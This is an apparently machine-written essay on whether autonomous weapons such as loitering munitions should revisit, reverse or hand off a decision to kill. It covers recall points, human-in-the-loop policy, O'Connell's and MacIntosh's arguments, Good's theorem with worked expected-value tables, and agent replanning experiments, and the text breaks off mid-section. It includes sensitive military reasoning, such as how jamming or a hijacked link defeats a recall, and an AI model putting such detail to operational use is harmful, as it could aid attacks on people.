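# Reconsideration of lethal decisions by autonomous weapons: when a machine should revisit, reverse or hand off a decision to kill

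## What does it mean to reconsider a decision to kill?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some strike seconds after activation, and others search for hours first. In the meantime, a truce may begin, a bus may stop beside the target, or the person who launched the weapon may come to think the attack is a mistake. Philosophers, lawyers and armed forces disagree about whether anyone must then reconsider the decision, what would justify cancelling it, and whether a person or the weapon should make that judgment.

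### One attack from launch to impact

The problem is easiest to see in loitering munitions. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) describe these as expendable uncrewed aircraft that hover over an area, detect a target and explode into it. They catalogue 24 models, which at least 16 states have acquired.

Suppose an army has lost soldiers to a mobile rocket launcher hidden in farmland. A commander authorises an attack on it. An operator programs a munition with the search area and target type, then launches it. The munition flies to the farmland and circles while its software compares the camera's images with the types of vehicle it can recognise. After forty minutes, the software classifies a vehicle under some trees as a rocket launcher. The munition commits to the attack by turning towards the vehicle and diving. During the dive it passes the last recall point,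 the latest moment at which anyone or anything can still stop or divert the attack, and a few seconds later it hits the vehicle.

Before a decision to kill takes effect, a person or the weapon's software could revisit it, reverse it or hand it off. Revisiting the decision means considering again whether it should stand, even if nothing changes as a result. Reversing it means cancelling it. Handing it off means passing it from the machine to a person, or from a person to the machine. How much of this is possible depends on the weapon's design and how far the attack has progressed.

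| Step | Who could revisit | Who could reverse | Possible hand-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation and launch | Commander and operator | Either, by not launching | Launch can leave the choice of vehicle to the machine |
| Search | Anyone with a working link to the munition; the software, if it checks for changes | Operator, by ending the mission; software, at a time limit or boundary | Operator takes over the search |
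| Classification | Operator, if the images arrive; software, by taking another pass | Operator, by rejecting the vehicle; software, if the match is poor | Machine asks a person to approve the target |
| Commitment and dive | The same, with seconds left | Operator, by ordering an abort; software, by breaking off | Almost no time for a person to take in the scene |
| After the last recall point | Anyone, to no effect | Nobody | None |

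A person's last chance to recall a munition comes earlier than that of the software on board, which doesn't have to wait for a signal to make a round trip. For a person to call off the attack, the image has to reach the ground station, the operator has to understand it and press a button, and the command has to travel back. By then the munition may be too low to pull out. Jamming widens the gap, because the person's last chance ends when the enemy cuts the link, perhaps long before the munition finds anything to attack. Every weapon has a last recall point. For a rifle it is the pull of the trigger, because nobody can stop a bullet at the skin and reconsider, as the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (2021) remarks in *Fire and Forget*.

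Several weapons now in service allow an operator to call them off in flight. One is the Harop, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI). According to IAI's sales brochure, *HAROP* (2025), it can stay in the air for nine hours, find and identify a target by camera, plan a route and dive, while a remote operator supervises and can abort the attack. The Switchblade, made by the American company AeroVironment, has a "wave-off" feature that lets the operator break off an attack and then send the munition back at the same target or at a different one. According to Defense Advancement's *AeroVironment Unveils New Loitering Missile System*, the operator can cancel "within seconds of impact". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that operators of earlier Switchblade 600s give up control at the final dive. Both accounts can be true if the dive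 is short, but Defense Advancement's repeats the seller's description, and neither gives a number of seconds.

The newest Switchblades keep the wave-off feature, according to ASDNews' *AV Unveils Next Generation of Switchblade Loitering Munition* (2025). The magazine Seapower reported that they also carry software that detects and classifies people, vehicles and vessels even when communications are poor. In those conditions, the weapon's sensors can still have the target in view after the operator has lost sight of it.

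IAI's older Harpy, which homes in on enemy radar emissions, is the usual example of a weapon that nobody can call off. IAI's *HARPY* (2025) advertises it as "fully autonomous" and "Fire and Forget", meaning that it needs no guidance or approval after launch. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* compares it with the HARM, a homing missile that also attacks air defences. A HARM flies for about four and a half minutes and some 55 miles, while a Harpy can search for two and a half hours and cover more than 300 miles, so whoever launches a Harpy is much less able to predict what will happen during its flight. Bode and Watts note that it remains unclear whether any armed force has used the Harpy in its autonomous mode. The Harop grew out of the Harpy, and according to an IAI source quoted in Vayu Aerospace's *IAI's family of loitering attack systems*, the main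 changes were a camera in place of the radar seeker and a human operator in the attack, to limit harm to bystanders.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Discussions of these weapons usually start from the US Defense Department's definition, which counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to attack it. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduces the definition, which comes from the department's Directive 3000.09. The wording dates from 2012 and changed very little in 2023, when the department dropped the word "human" before "operator", as Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) noted. More changes may follow. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions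 Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 giving the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.

The word "can" in the definition means that it includes weapons an operator is able to override, as long as they do not need an operator in order to attack. A weapon can therefore be both autonomous and recallable. MacIntosh uses the term more narrowly, to mean a fire-and-forget weapon. This difference matters for reconsideration because the design of a fire-and-forget weapon rules out human reversal after launch, whereas with a recallable weapon, someone must still decide whether to call it back.

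Two other phrases, "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", describe the person's role. In the first arrangement a person must approve each attack, while in the second the machine attacks unless a person vetoes it. If the operator does nothing, whether through distraction, hesitation or a dead radio, the weapon strikes only in the second. Just Security roughly matches the first arrangement to what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, and the second to its "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the Pentagon's policy, which instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

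The same drone could have an operator in the loop or on the loop, depending on the operator's orders. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can run a whole attack by itself, and has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But in a 2023 interview that Just Security cites, the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final call to engage or abort, which puts the person in the loop. By contrast, the V2U, a munition that Russia deployed in February 2025 and that Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous, can reportedly find, choose and attack a target with no operator involved at any stage.

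The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* already contains a rule about reversing a decision to kill or handing it off. If a weapon cannot complete an attack as its commander and operator intended, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". In the farmland case, a munition that had found nothing by the end of its allotted time would have to stop or ask its operator. The rule does not require a weapon to reconsider an attack that is going as planned, which is the situation that divides philosophers most.

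"Reconsider" can also refer to two different decisions. The commander decided to attack a rocket launcher somewhere in the farmland, and the software picked out the vehicle under the trees. A person who now checks that vehicle is reviewing the commander's decision, but is also the first human to assess this particular target and the people in it. Just Security describes a case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is uncertain whether the original approval covers hunting them down one by one. A person who paused the swarm at that point would be making a decision that nobody had yet made, and could do so without doubting the original order.

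### Three questions and where they came from

MacIntosh considers the moment when an autonomous weapon has followed its program and is about to kill, and asks three questions. Should the decision always be reconsidered, in the sense of revisiting whether the weapon should be allowed to kill? In the particular case, should it be reconsidered in the stronger sense of being reversed? If either is called for, should a human or the weapon do it?

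Whether a weapon should revisit a decision to kill, reverse it or hand it off to a human are largely separate questions. An air force could require a final review of every strike and still expect to cancel only one in a hundred. Somebody else might want many more cancellations but trust software to make them, for example by aborting whenever the camera detects a child. Reversing a decision requires some kind of review first, but a review need not lead to a reversal. MacIntosh compares reconsideration to the final phone call to a governor who might stay an execution. The procedure guarantees the call, the call seldom saves the prisoner, and a human makes the decision. Someone could defend one of these features while objecting to another.

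People often confuse whether a decision to kill should have a final check with who or what should make that check. Evidence that frightened or exhausted operators make poor choices in the last seconds is a reason not to give them the final check, but it is not a reason to go without one, since software might do it. Similarly, a machine's failure to recognise a surrendering soldier is a reason to want another safeguard, but it does not show that a person watching a blurred video feed would do better.

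The chapter grew out of a longer paper for a November 2014 conference on the ethics of autonomous weapons, sponsored by the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. MacIntosh argues against three named opponents that a human decision close to the killing is sometimes the worse arrangement. The international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell, in *Banning Autonomous Killing* (2014), argued that a human being must make the ultimate decision to kill at or very near the time of impact. Christof Heyns, a United Nations special rapporteur, called in April 2013 for a moratorium on taking fully autonomous weapons past the design stage until a panel of experts could work out an international policy. Peter Asaro argued in 2016 that the law should adopt the public's expectation of meaningful human control over weapons, and suspected that the dignity of the person killed also requires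 a human killer.

### The launcher MacIntosh has in mind

Judging when a decision to kill is worth reconsidering requires a standard for the original decision. MacIntosh takes part of this standard from international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Distinction concerns whom to attack. MacIntosh describes it as targeting combatants before civilians, but the legal rule is stricter and forbids targeting civilians at all. Necessity allows violence only in pursuit of an important military objective. Proportionality forbids violence out of scale with the value of that objective, and lawyers apply it mainly to the harm an attack is likely to do to nearby civilians.

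Liability is a moral idea and does not match the legal categories exactly. A person is liable to be killed if killing them would not wrong them in the circumstances, for instance because of the threat they pose. The crew loading the rocket launcher are plausibly liable. An army cook asleep in the farmhouse may be a lawful target as a member of the enemy's forces, but philosophers dispute whether membership alone makes the cook liable.

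The last element, moral expected utility, combines the moral stakes with uncertainty. For each possible outcome of an act, one multiplies its moral value by its probability given the act, and then adds up the results:

MEU(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × V(outcome)

In the farmland attack, suppose that destroying the rocket launcher is worth +10, hitting a farmer's truck by mistake is worth −50, and not attacking is worth 0. If the commander is 90 per cent sure that the vehicle is the launcher, attacking scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = +4, which is better than not attacking. If a clearer image then lowers that confidence to 70 per cent, the score falls to 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8, and the operator should abort. With these values, attacking is better only when the probability that the vehicle is the launcher exceeds five in six. The right act changed because the evidence changed, so aborting does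 not imply that the commander made a mistake at launch.

MacIntosh assumes that the person who launches the weapon already reasons this way. The launcher is rational, has morally approvable goals and tries to maximise moral expected utility. She has considered the law of war and how the weapon is likely to behave where she means to use it, and she acts on the best information available at the time.

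The value of a second look depends on this assumption. If the decision was sound on the evidence at launch, a second look can improve on it only when new facts have come to light, as in the farmland example, and MacIntosh accepts that such facts can oblige a person to abort. Without new facts, it can only leave a good decision alone or make it worse. But if the commander was exhausted, wanted revenge for the dead soldiers, or copied down the wrong map reference, a second look could catch a decision that was bad from the beginning. It may then be right to call off the attack even though nothing in the farmland has changed since the launch. MacIntosh does not estimate how often real launches result from such bad decisions.

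The set-up is also lopsided. In several of MacIntosh's cases, the launcher judges clearly and the person who could recall the weapon is confused, tempted or squeamish, although the two may be the same officer an hour apart. The earlier judgment sometimes deserves more trust, for example when the officer planned the attack at leisure and would have to review it under fire. But a careless officer can feel just as sure as a careful one of having thought the attack through. Before relying on MacIntosh's conclusions, an army would have to show that its own officers judge as clearly as the launchers in those cases.

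## Should a lethal decision always be looked at again before impact?

### O'Connell's case for a human decision near impact

O'Connell argues that a person must decide in the last moments before every lethal attack. She reasons that law and morality forbid killing except where it is necessary, and that what counts as necessary varies with the circumstances. In a battle, soldiers may kill enemy combatants without warning, but where conditions are closer to policing, the state may kill only when immediately necessary to save a life. Somebody has to judge which situation applies and whether this particular death is necessary.

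That judgment takes more than knowing the rules. O'Connell writes that even a president or a soldier with a legal right to kill is making a moral choice, and that in rare cases conscience may require a person to defy the law. She thinks computers may well learn to do what experienced battlefield lawyers do now, just as they learned to make the subjective decisions needed to win at chess, which people once doubted they could do. But conscience, common sense and intuition seem to her impossible to program. Even if somebody did program a conscience, she would not leave the decision to the machine, because nobody could hold it accountable. Criminal responsibility for a killing requires a guilty state of mind, which a computer does not have.

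The argument so far supports having a human decide, but it leaves open when. The lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher had argued that people are always involved in the decision, since they build and program the weapons. O'Connell replied that the programming might happen months or years before the killing, and she called distance in time "the critical issue". The existing rules on killing developed over centuries when death usually came soon after the choice to use a weapon. She therefore proposed a treaty requiring a human to make the ultimate decision at, or very near, the time of lethal impact.

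O'Connell left negotiators to decide how near is near enough, and suggested that the answer might differ between an attack on a single enemy fighter and one on a squadron of attack drones. She made an exception for defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets. These could "arguably" be more automatic, as long as they operate over the state's own territory or the high seas. But her rule would also cover some weapons that nobody calls autonomous, such as intercontinental ballistic missiles. A person decides to launch the missile, but nobody can stop it during the many minutes before it lands. She suggested that a treaty might oblige states to refit these missiles so that a human could abort the attack in flight.

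In the missile example, a human has already decided to launch, presumably after much thought, but O'Connell does not consider that enough because the decision is half an hour old when people die. In effect, she wants someone to revisit every decision to kill that takes more than a short time to carry out.

Her appeal to conscience supports this better than her appeal to accountability. Accountability requires an identifiable person who gave the order, and a court can try a commander for an order given a month before the deaths. Conscience depends much more on timing. A commander who authorises an attack on a rocket launcher somewhere in the farmland cannot weigh the lives of a family that will drive up forty minutes later. If conscience must respond to the people who are about to die, someone needs to know who they are, and that information often arrives late.

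O'Connell's later essay, *Banning Autonomous Weapons* (2023), puts more weight on unpredictability. She argues that the software in these weapons learns as it takes in data, so even its programmers cannot foresee whom it will select. A programmer might specify members of Islamic State as targets, and the weapon might "learn" to attack anti-government protesters in Iran, because much of the data that fits one group also fits the other. This worry applies mainly to weapons that keep learning in the field. The munition over the farmland compares images with a fixed list of vehicle types, so it cannot add a new kind of target during the flight, though it can still mistake a truck for a launcher.

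O'Connell considers machines' lack of a conscience an insurmountable barrier, even if engineers solve their unpredictability. She writes that respect for human dignity requires a person to be present when the decision to take a life is made. She also endorses four conditions from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey. The human in control must be fully aware of the specific attack situation, be able to perceive unexpected changes, be able to suspend or abort the attack, and have time to deliberate on the attack's significance. She accepts that requiring this much human involvement amounts to a ban on autonomous weapons.

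Sharkey's last condition is in tension with her earlier rule, because an operator who decides closer to impact has fresher information but less time to think about it. An operator who presses "approve" two seconds before impact decides very near the time of death but has had no time to deliberate, while one who thinks it over for five minutes has deliberated about a scene that may since have changed.

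### Why a free look should never hurt

MacIntosh, who opposes O'Connell's rule, sums up the natural argument for rechecking every lethal decision by asking, "what could it cost?" A second look might prevent a moral mistake, and if it finds no problem, the attack goes ahead as before.

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good published a theorem in decision theory that supports this. He imagined an agent who has to choose an act and can first make an observation without losing anything by it. He proved that observing first never lowers her expected utility, and raises it if the observation could change which act is best. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces similar arguments back to the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, in 1931, and to an unpublished note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey.

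Suppose the observation has possible results E₁, E₂ and so on, exactly one of which will occur. Write EU(A | E) for the expected utility of act A once the agent has learned result E. If she chooses without looking, she has to pick one act for all the possible results, so the best she can do is

V(no look) = max over A of Σ P(E) × EU(A | E)

If she looks first, she can pick the best act for each result separately:

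V(look) = Σ P(E) × max over A of EU(A | E)

The proof starts with A*, the best act for an agent who does not look. If she does look, A* is still open to her whatever result she observes, so the best act given that result is at least as good as A*. This holds for every result, so it also holds on average, and V(look) is at least as large as V(no look).

In the farmland case, the acts are striking and aborting, and the observation might be one more pass with the camera. If the picture confirms a rocket launcher, the operator strikes as planned. If it shows a farmer's truck, she aborts and avoids a disaster. If it is too unclear to help, she does what she would have done without it.

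Poor image quality is no objection to looking, provided the operator gives a poor image no more weight than it deserves. Good assumed that the agent learns something for certain, but an operator watching a grainy video may only become somewhat more confident that there is a child in the yard. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended Good's result to agents who update on uncertain evidence of this kind.

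### How war breaks the theorem's conditions

Good himself attached the condition "provided that the cost is negligible", and the proof relies on several others. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* lists some that are easy to miss. The agent must be certain that she will update her beliefs correctly after looking and then choose the best act. Looking must also change nothing else, so that each act is worth as much after the look as before.

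One of Schwarz's counterexamples involves a reliable predictor. You may take a black box or a white box, and you may first glance out of the window to check for rain. If the predictor expected you to glance, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If she expected you not to, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. You think each prediction equally likely. On a theory that counts only what your choices cause, you do better not to glance. If you don't glance, you take the white box, which has an expected payoff of $1. If you do, you become confident that the predictor foresaw it and take the black box, which by your current estimate is worth only 50 cents on average. Glancing is worse because the predictor set the payoffs according to whether she expected you to look, regardless of the weather.

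An enemy who knows about the review can also change what the reviewer sees. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee breaks down in games between opponents, where an agent's actions alter the probabilities of the states she is uncertain about. If a rocket crew knows that every strike against them has to wait for an operator's approval, they can park beside a school bus whenever they hear a drone, or jam the link.

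A review can have drawbacks even against an enemy who plans less cleverly. The most obvious is delay. MacIntosh argues that in what he calls speed and efficiency cases, a weapon that must wait for an operator to approve each action kills fewer of the right people and spares fewer of the others. He makes the same objection to an operator on the loop if the machine has to slow down to leave time for a veto.

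How much the delay from another check matters depends on the attack. A munition that has circled for forty minutes can usually wait another twenty seconds. But if twenty munitions each find a vehicle in the same minute, and one operator needs fifteen seconds to check each of them, the last munition waits five minutes, by which time its target may have gone. Against missiles closing on a ship, even one fifteen-second check could be too long. O'Connell and MacIntosh disagree least about such cases, because O'Connell's exception for defensive systems already covers many of the fastest engagements, including some of MacIntosh's own examples, such as an automatic system protecting an aircraft carrier. They still disagree about fast offensive attacks.

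A weapon that a human can recall by radio must be able to receive messages, and an enemy might learn to send them. MacIntosh argues that if a mission already has high moral expected utility, adding a recall feature could lower that utility by exposing the weapon to hackers who would use it for evil. O'Connell's refitted missiles would have the same weakness. Anyone who stole the abort code for a country's missiles could disarm them in flight, and its government would have to worry that someone had already stolen the code.

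The objection that a link could be hacked depends on what the link can do. If the receiver accepts only an abort command, a hacker can waste the munition. Sending it against a new target would be far worse, but a hacker can do that only if the link accepts new targets. The Switchblade's ability to switch targets in flight is more useful to its owner than an abort command alone, but it would be more dangerous if a hacker controlled it.

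Some weapons can't be recalled once fired. MacIntosh argues that if the rules required someone to reconsider at the point of lethality, nobody could use a gun, because a bullet leaves no time to think again. That refutes a rule requiring review at the instant of impact, but O'Connell asks only for a decision "very near" that time, and a person who pulls a trigger easily meets her standard. MacIntosh's argument is stronger against her rule when an unstoppable weapon takes a while to arrive, as with a long-range artillery shell or a ballistic missile. Her rule would require redesigning or banning such a weapon, even if using it would save lives on balance.

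Under Good's theorem, reviewing an attack that nobody can stop has no value, because no choice remains, but it does no harm either. A rule that forbids any weapon whose attacks cannot be reviewed after launch would be harmful. With such a weapon, the useful time for a second review is just before launch. MacIntosh adds that the launcher may still have a duty to warn the target if they discover a mistake while a slow weapon is in flight and can send a signal that arrives first.

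The remaining condition is that the reviewer, like Good's agent, always makes the best choice after looking. Real people don't always do so. MacIntosh worries that a person who is excessively squeamish until the mission is over would call off an attack that morality requires. He also worries that clumsy operators might spoil a distinction the machine had drawn correctly, for instance when it had used metal detectors to tell who is carrying a weapon. Showing more to a reviewer who tends to overreact can make her choices worse.

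MacIntosh also argues against "always" on grounds that don't depend on these practical drawbacks. It is always logically possible that a decision is wrong. If that were reason enough to reconsider, it would also be reason to reconsider the new decision, and nobody could ever act. A rule that demands exactly one final check avoids this regress, but its defenders must explain why one check is enough. They will probably have to say that the drawbacks of another check would outweigh its likely benefits, and the same reasoning can count against the first check.

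### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how these costs add up. Take the attack in the farmland again, but with more at stake than before: a right hit is worth G = 10, and hitting the wrong vehicle does harm L = 100. The chance that the software has picked a wrong target is p = 0.05. If the munition strikes without a review, the expected value is

(1 − p)G − pL = 9.5 − 5 = 4.5

Now add a reviewer, who catches a share d = 0.8 of the wrong targets and falsely aborts a share f = 0.1 of the right ones. An abort is worth zero. The review gains the harm it prevents and loses the good strikes it cancels:

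pdL − (1 − p)fG = 4 − 0.95 = 3.05

Review raises the value of the attack from 4.5 to 7.55, even though the reviewer is far from perfect and cancels one good strike in ten, because a wrong hit is ten times as bad as a right hit is good.

Now suppose the review takes long enough that 20 per cent of the vehicles, right and wrong alike, get away before the munition can strike. The value drops to 80 per cent of 7.55, which is 6.04. Suppose also that the radio link gives an enemy a 1 per cent chance of hijacking the munition, which would mean a loss of 200. The value is now 0.99 × 6.04 − 0.01 × 200, or about 3.98, which is worse than striking without a review. With only the delay or only the hijacking risk, the review would still have been better than no review. If the link could transmit only an abort, a hijacker could do no more than waste the munition, and the value would recover to about 5.98.

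| Situation | No review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of a wrong target, costless review | 4.50 | 7.55 |
| The same, but 20% of targets escape | 4.50 | 6.04 |
| The same, but 1% risk of a hijack and no escapes | 4.50 | 5.47 |
| Escapes and hijack risk together | 4.50 | 3.98 |
| Escapes, and a link that can only abort | 4.50 | 5.98 |
| 1% chance of a wrong target, costless review | 8.90 | 8.71 |
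| The same, with an ideal reviewer | 8.90 | 8.90 |

In the bottom two rows, review makes the expected result worse because the reviewer aborts every time something looks wrong. When the chance of a wrong target is only 1 per cent, review lowers the expected value by 0.19, even though it has no penalty of its own. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which shows that such a review never leaves an ideal agent worse off. Striking has a positive expected value as long as the chance of error is below G/(G + L), which here is 10/110, or about 9 per cent. Only about 7.5 per cent of the vehicles this reviewer flags as wrong really are, because wrong targets are so rare that most of her alarms are false. An ideal agent would strike despite the alarm. With these numbers, review would not help her, since nothing she could see would change her mind.

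Few people would want to serve under an officer who fires on a vehicle after a reviewer has warned that it may be a family car. Those who object probably think that a wrong hit is more than ten times as bad as a right hit is good. The result depends heavily on L, which nobody knows how to measure. If L were 1,000, the threshold would fall to about 1 per cent, so the officer should heed the alarm, and the review would gain about 7 points per strike.

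The value of a review also depends on the reviewer. At the original 5 per cent error rate, and assuming the review has no other drawbacks, it stops being worthwhile if she cancels more than about 42 per cent of the good strikes or catches fewer than 19 per cent of the wrong targets. MacIntosh's squeamish officer would have to be extremely reluctant to strike to cancel that many good ones. But a reviewer could easily catch too few wrong targets if she sees the same blurred image as the software and is fooled by the same tarpaulin.

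A commander will seldom know the true error rate, and underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. A commander who believes the rate is 1 per cent when it is really 5 per cent will drop the review and lose 3.05 on every strike, while one who makes the opposite mistake will keep the review and lose only 0.19. With these values, a 6 per cent chance that the higher rate is the true one is enough to justify the review. This is a good reason to make review the default when a weapon is new or the terrain is unfamiliar, even for someone who accepts everything MacIntosh says about costs.

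The example is crude in other ways. It measures dead civilians and a destroyed launcher on one scale, which many philosophers reject and the law does not simply do. It treats an aborted strike as a total loss, though the munition may be able to make another pass. It also holds the error rate fixed, but officers who know that somebody will check their work may launch on weaker evidence, which would offset some of the benefit of the review.

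O'Connell would make the more basic objection that the calculation gives no value to a person's taking responsibility for the death, so software with the same d and f would do equally well. If she is right that human conscience matters in itself, the calculation omits the main purpose of human review. But her view would still need some limit, or it would require a human check even when the check was sure to get more innocent people killed.

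### Experiments on how often to reconsider

Computer scientists faced a version of this problem when building agents that carry out plans in a changing environment. An agent that never reconsiders will pursue goals that no longer exist, but one that reconsiders constantly gets little done. The philosopher Cariani argued in 2024 that working out good policies for when artificial agents should reconsider had become an urgent theoretical task.

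David Kinny and Michael Georgeff ran the classic experiments on reconsideration in 1991. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which holes appear and disappear and an agent scores points by reaching them in time. The agents followed a design based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of plans. A "bold" agent carried out its whole plan before reconsidering it, while a "cautious" agent reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, and cautious agents did better when it changed fast.

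Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, added an agent that chose for itself when to reconsider. They ran 25 trials of 15,000 time steps each on a 20-by-20 grid. They varied how fast the world changed (on a scale from 1 to 80) and how long planning took (0, 1, 2 or 4 steps). They scored each agent by the share of available points it collected.

The new agent, called adaptive, used a simple rule. It estimated the likely distance to the nearest new hole from how often new holes tended to appear. If the hole it was heading for was closer than that, it kept going. Otherwise it stopped to reconsider.

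When planning took no time, the adaptive agent beat both others at every speed of change. The bold agent beat the cautious one up to a speed of about 28, and above that the cautious agent did better. As planning became slower, the cautious agent's score fell most, because it made a new plan after every step. The adaptive agent's score fell to about the bold agent's level, but it needed far fewer moves to reach that score.

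Bold agents sometimes did better than cautious ones even when planning was free, which Good's theorem seems to rule out. Schut and Wooldridge say only that sticking to a plan makes sense in a world that seldom changes. A plausible explanation is that these agents were not the ideal agents Good's theorem assumes. They always headed for the nearest hole without considering what came after it, so a cautious agent could keep abandoning good routes for slightly nearer holes. If so, they failed in the same way as the reviewer in the worked example, by responding badly to free information.

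The adaptive agent also reconsidered sooner when planning took longer, although slow planning might seem a reason to reconsider less often. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change while the agent is planning, so the plan goes out of date earlier. An army with a slow approval process may be in a similar position, as an approval may need checking again by the time it arrives.

More recent experiments with language models have found much the same pattern. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B, a model well behind those of late 2026, play a Minecraft-like survival game and search for a route through a partly hidden network. They told it to make a new plan at every step, every two steps, every four and so on, or never. It performed best at an intermediate frequency. In the network task, it backtracked most when it planned at every step,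 which suggests that it kept changing its plan. Delay cannot explain this, because both environments paused until the model responded.

*PilotRL* (2025) reports the opposite. Its agent, which followed instructions in a simple grid world, did best when it updated its plan at every step. Updating only every five steps lowered its success rate by 14.96 per cent and made it take longer routes. This agent was trained with a method that updates the plan at every step, whereas Paglieri and colleagues tested a model with no special training in planning. They assume that frequent replanning does most damage when the new plans are poor, which may explain why it did not hurt an agent trained to plan. By the same reasoning, frequent reviews would do less harm in an army with careful and well-informed reviewers than in one whose reviewers are tired and guessing.

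None of these games involves killing, and their scoring does not separate recoverable mistakes from irreversible ones, a difference that matters a great deal in war. In Tileworld, going to the wrong hole only wastes a few moves. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the problem because it counts failed attempts separately from final success. It compares cautious agents, which planned only on what they had observed, with bold agents, which filled the gaps with assumptions and committed to a complete plan. Both kinds solved about the same number of problems. The cautious agents usually had far fewer failed attempts, although in a set of household tasks one type of cautious agent failed more often than its bold counterpart. The bold agents needed about 40 per cent fewer calls to the model when they had reliable statistics about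 the hidden facts. Huang and colleagues recommend caution in unfamiliar, high-stakes settings.

If a failed attempt kills a family, it doesn't help that the agent would have found the launcher on its next try. Huang and colleagues also found that the models treated the statistics almost as facts. If an operator told a weapon that behaved this way that most vehicles in the area belonged to the enemy, it might act as if all of them did.

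On whether a decision should always be looked at again, the experiments conflict with O'Connell less than they first appear to. They count against making a whole new decision at every opportunity, but Schut and Wooldridge's adaptive agent did run a check at every step. It compared two distances, which took almost no effort, and fully reconsidered only when the comparison suggested that doing so might help. Engineers who build robots controlled by language models have begun to use a similar approach. In *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026), a controller decides at each possible point whether to call the planner, and gives every call a deadline because replanning slows down as the record of past events grows.

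A munition could check many times a second whether the target vehicle had moved, whether anyone had walked into view or whether its time limit had passed, and ask for a full review only if something had changed. Its designers would have to decide what it should do if no answer comes before the deadline. If it breaks off, the enemy can save the vehicle by jamming its communications link. If it attacks anyway, the review protects nobody whenever the link is down.

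Such a check also has to detect the things that matter. Paglieri and colleagues found that instructing a model to plan only when necessary did not work reliably. The model tended to plan always or never, so they had to train it to plan only when needed. Software that has already mistaken a farmer's truck for a rocket launcher may detect nothing in the next image that would trigger a request for help.

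## Can it be right to rule out reconsideration in advance?

The agents in those experiments could keep reconsidering for as long as they ran. A commander can give up the option to reconsider before an attack begins, either by choosing a weapon that nobody can recall or by forbidding the operators to abort. MacIntosh defends this on three grounds: the planner may have judged better than anyone will later, the long-term effects of following through may outweigh the immediate horror, or the benefit may come from being predictably committed.

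### When the planner knew best

Suppose the commander in the farmland case plans the attack in a quiet headquarters, with good maps and a lawyer. She concludes that the strike is justified even though the rocket crew are probably young conscripts, and she expects that anyone who watches them on a screen will want to spare them. MacIntosh thinks the commander may rule out a recall. If she is tempted to spare the crew herself an hour later, she can remind herself that she was probably better placed to judge when she made the plan.

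MacIntosh takes this account of planning from Michael Bratman, whose theory also informed the Tileworld agents. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman starts from the fact that people have little time to think and must coordinate with others and with their own later selves. A plan helps them only if it settles a question, so they need good habits about when to reopen that question. Someone with good habits can rationally stick to a plan even when reconsidering would have turned out better. But those habits include reconsidering a plan when circumstances change in important ways. Bratman's theory therefore supports a presumption against reconsidering, which is weaker than a ban.

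In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), Richard Holton argues that temptation often changes people's judgment as well as their desires. A smoker who has resolved to quit may, with a cigarette in her hand, sincerely conclude that one more will do no harm. If she reconsiders then, she does so with judgment that temptation has already distorted. Holton thinks she can be rational in refusing to reconsider, because she formed the resolution to withstand exactly this inclination.

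An operator can refuse to reconsider whether conscripts should die and still watch for a civilian bus, just as a smoker can keep her resolution to quit and still notice a fire. The risk that an operator will be tempted to abort is therefore a good reason to limit the grounds on which she may do so, but a much weaker reason to buy a weapon that cannot be aborted. A limit is harder to enforce, however, because a tempted operator may persuade herself that one of the permitted grounds applies. An army would have to compare how often that happens with how often something during the flight should stop the attack.

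### When the benefit comes later

MacIntosh illustrates long-term effects with the decision to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki in the hope of saving more lives than the bombs took. He says that anyone who accepted that reasoning should not have radioed the planes to call off the mission, however horrible the immediate prospect. He adds that many people now dispute this rationale and think the real purpose was to intimidate the Soviet Union. He takes no position on the history.

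The example is also poor for anyone who accepts the legal ban on targeting civilians, because they will reject the bombing whatever it achieved. A lawful case would be destroying a bridge, with the soldiers on it, to end a siege that is starving a city. The planner has already weighed the horror of those deaths, so a clear-headed officer who reconsidered during the flight would reach the same conclusion and let the attack go ahead. That gives her a reason not to reverse the decision, but no reason to avoid revisiting it unless she expects to reason badly under strain. In that case, she is relying on the planning argument after all.

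### Kavka's paradox

When the benefit of a decision comes from being committed to it, allowing a review can do harm even if the reviewer judges perfectly, because an enemy who expects reconsideration has less to fear. Philosophers analyzed this problem for nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

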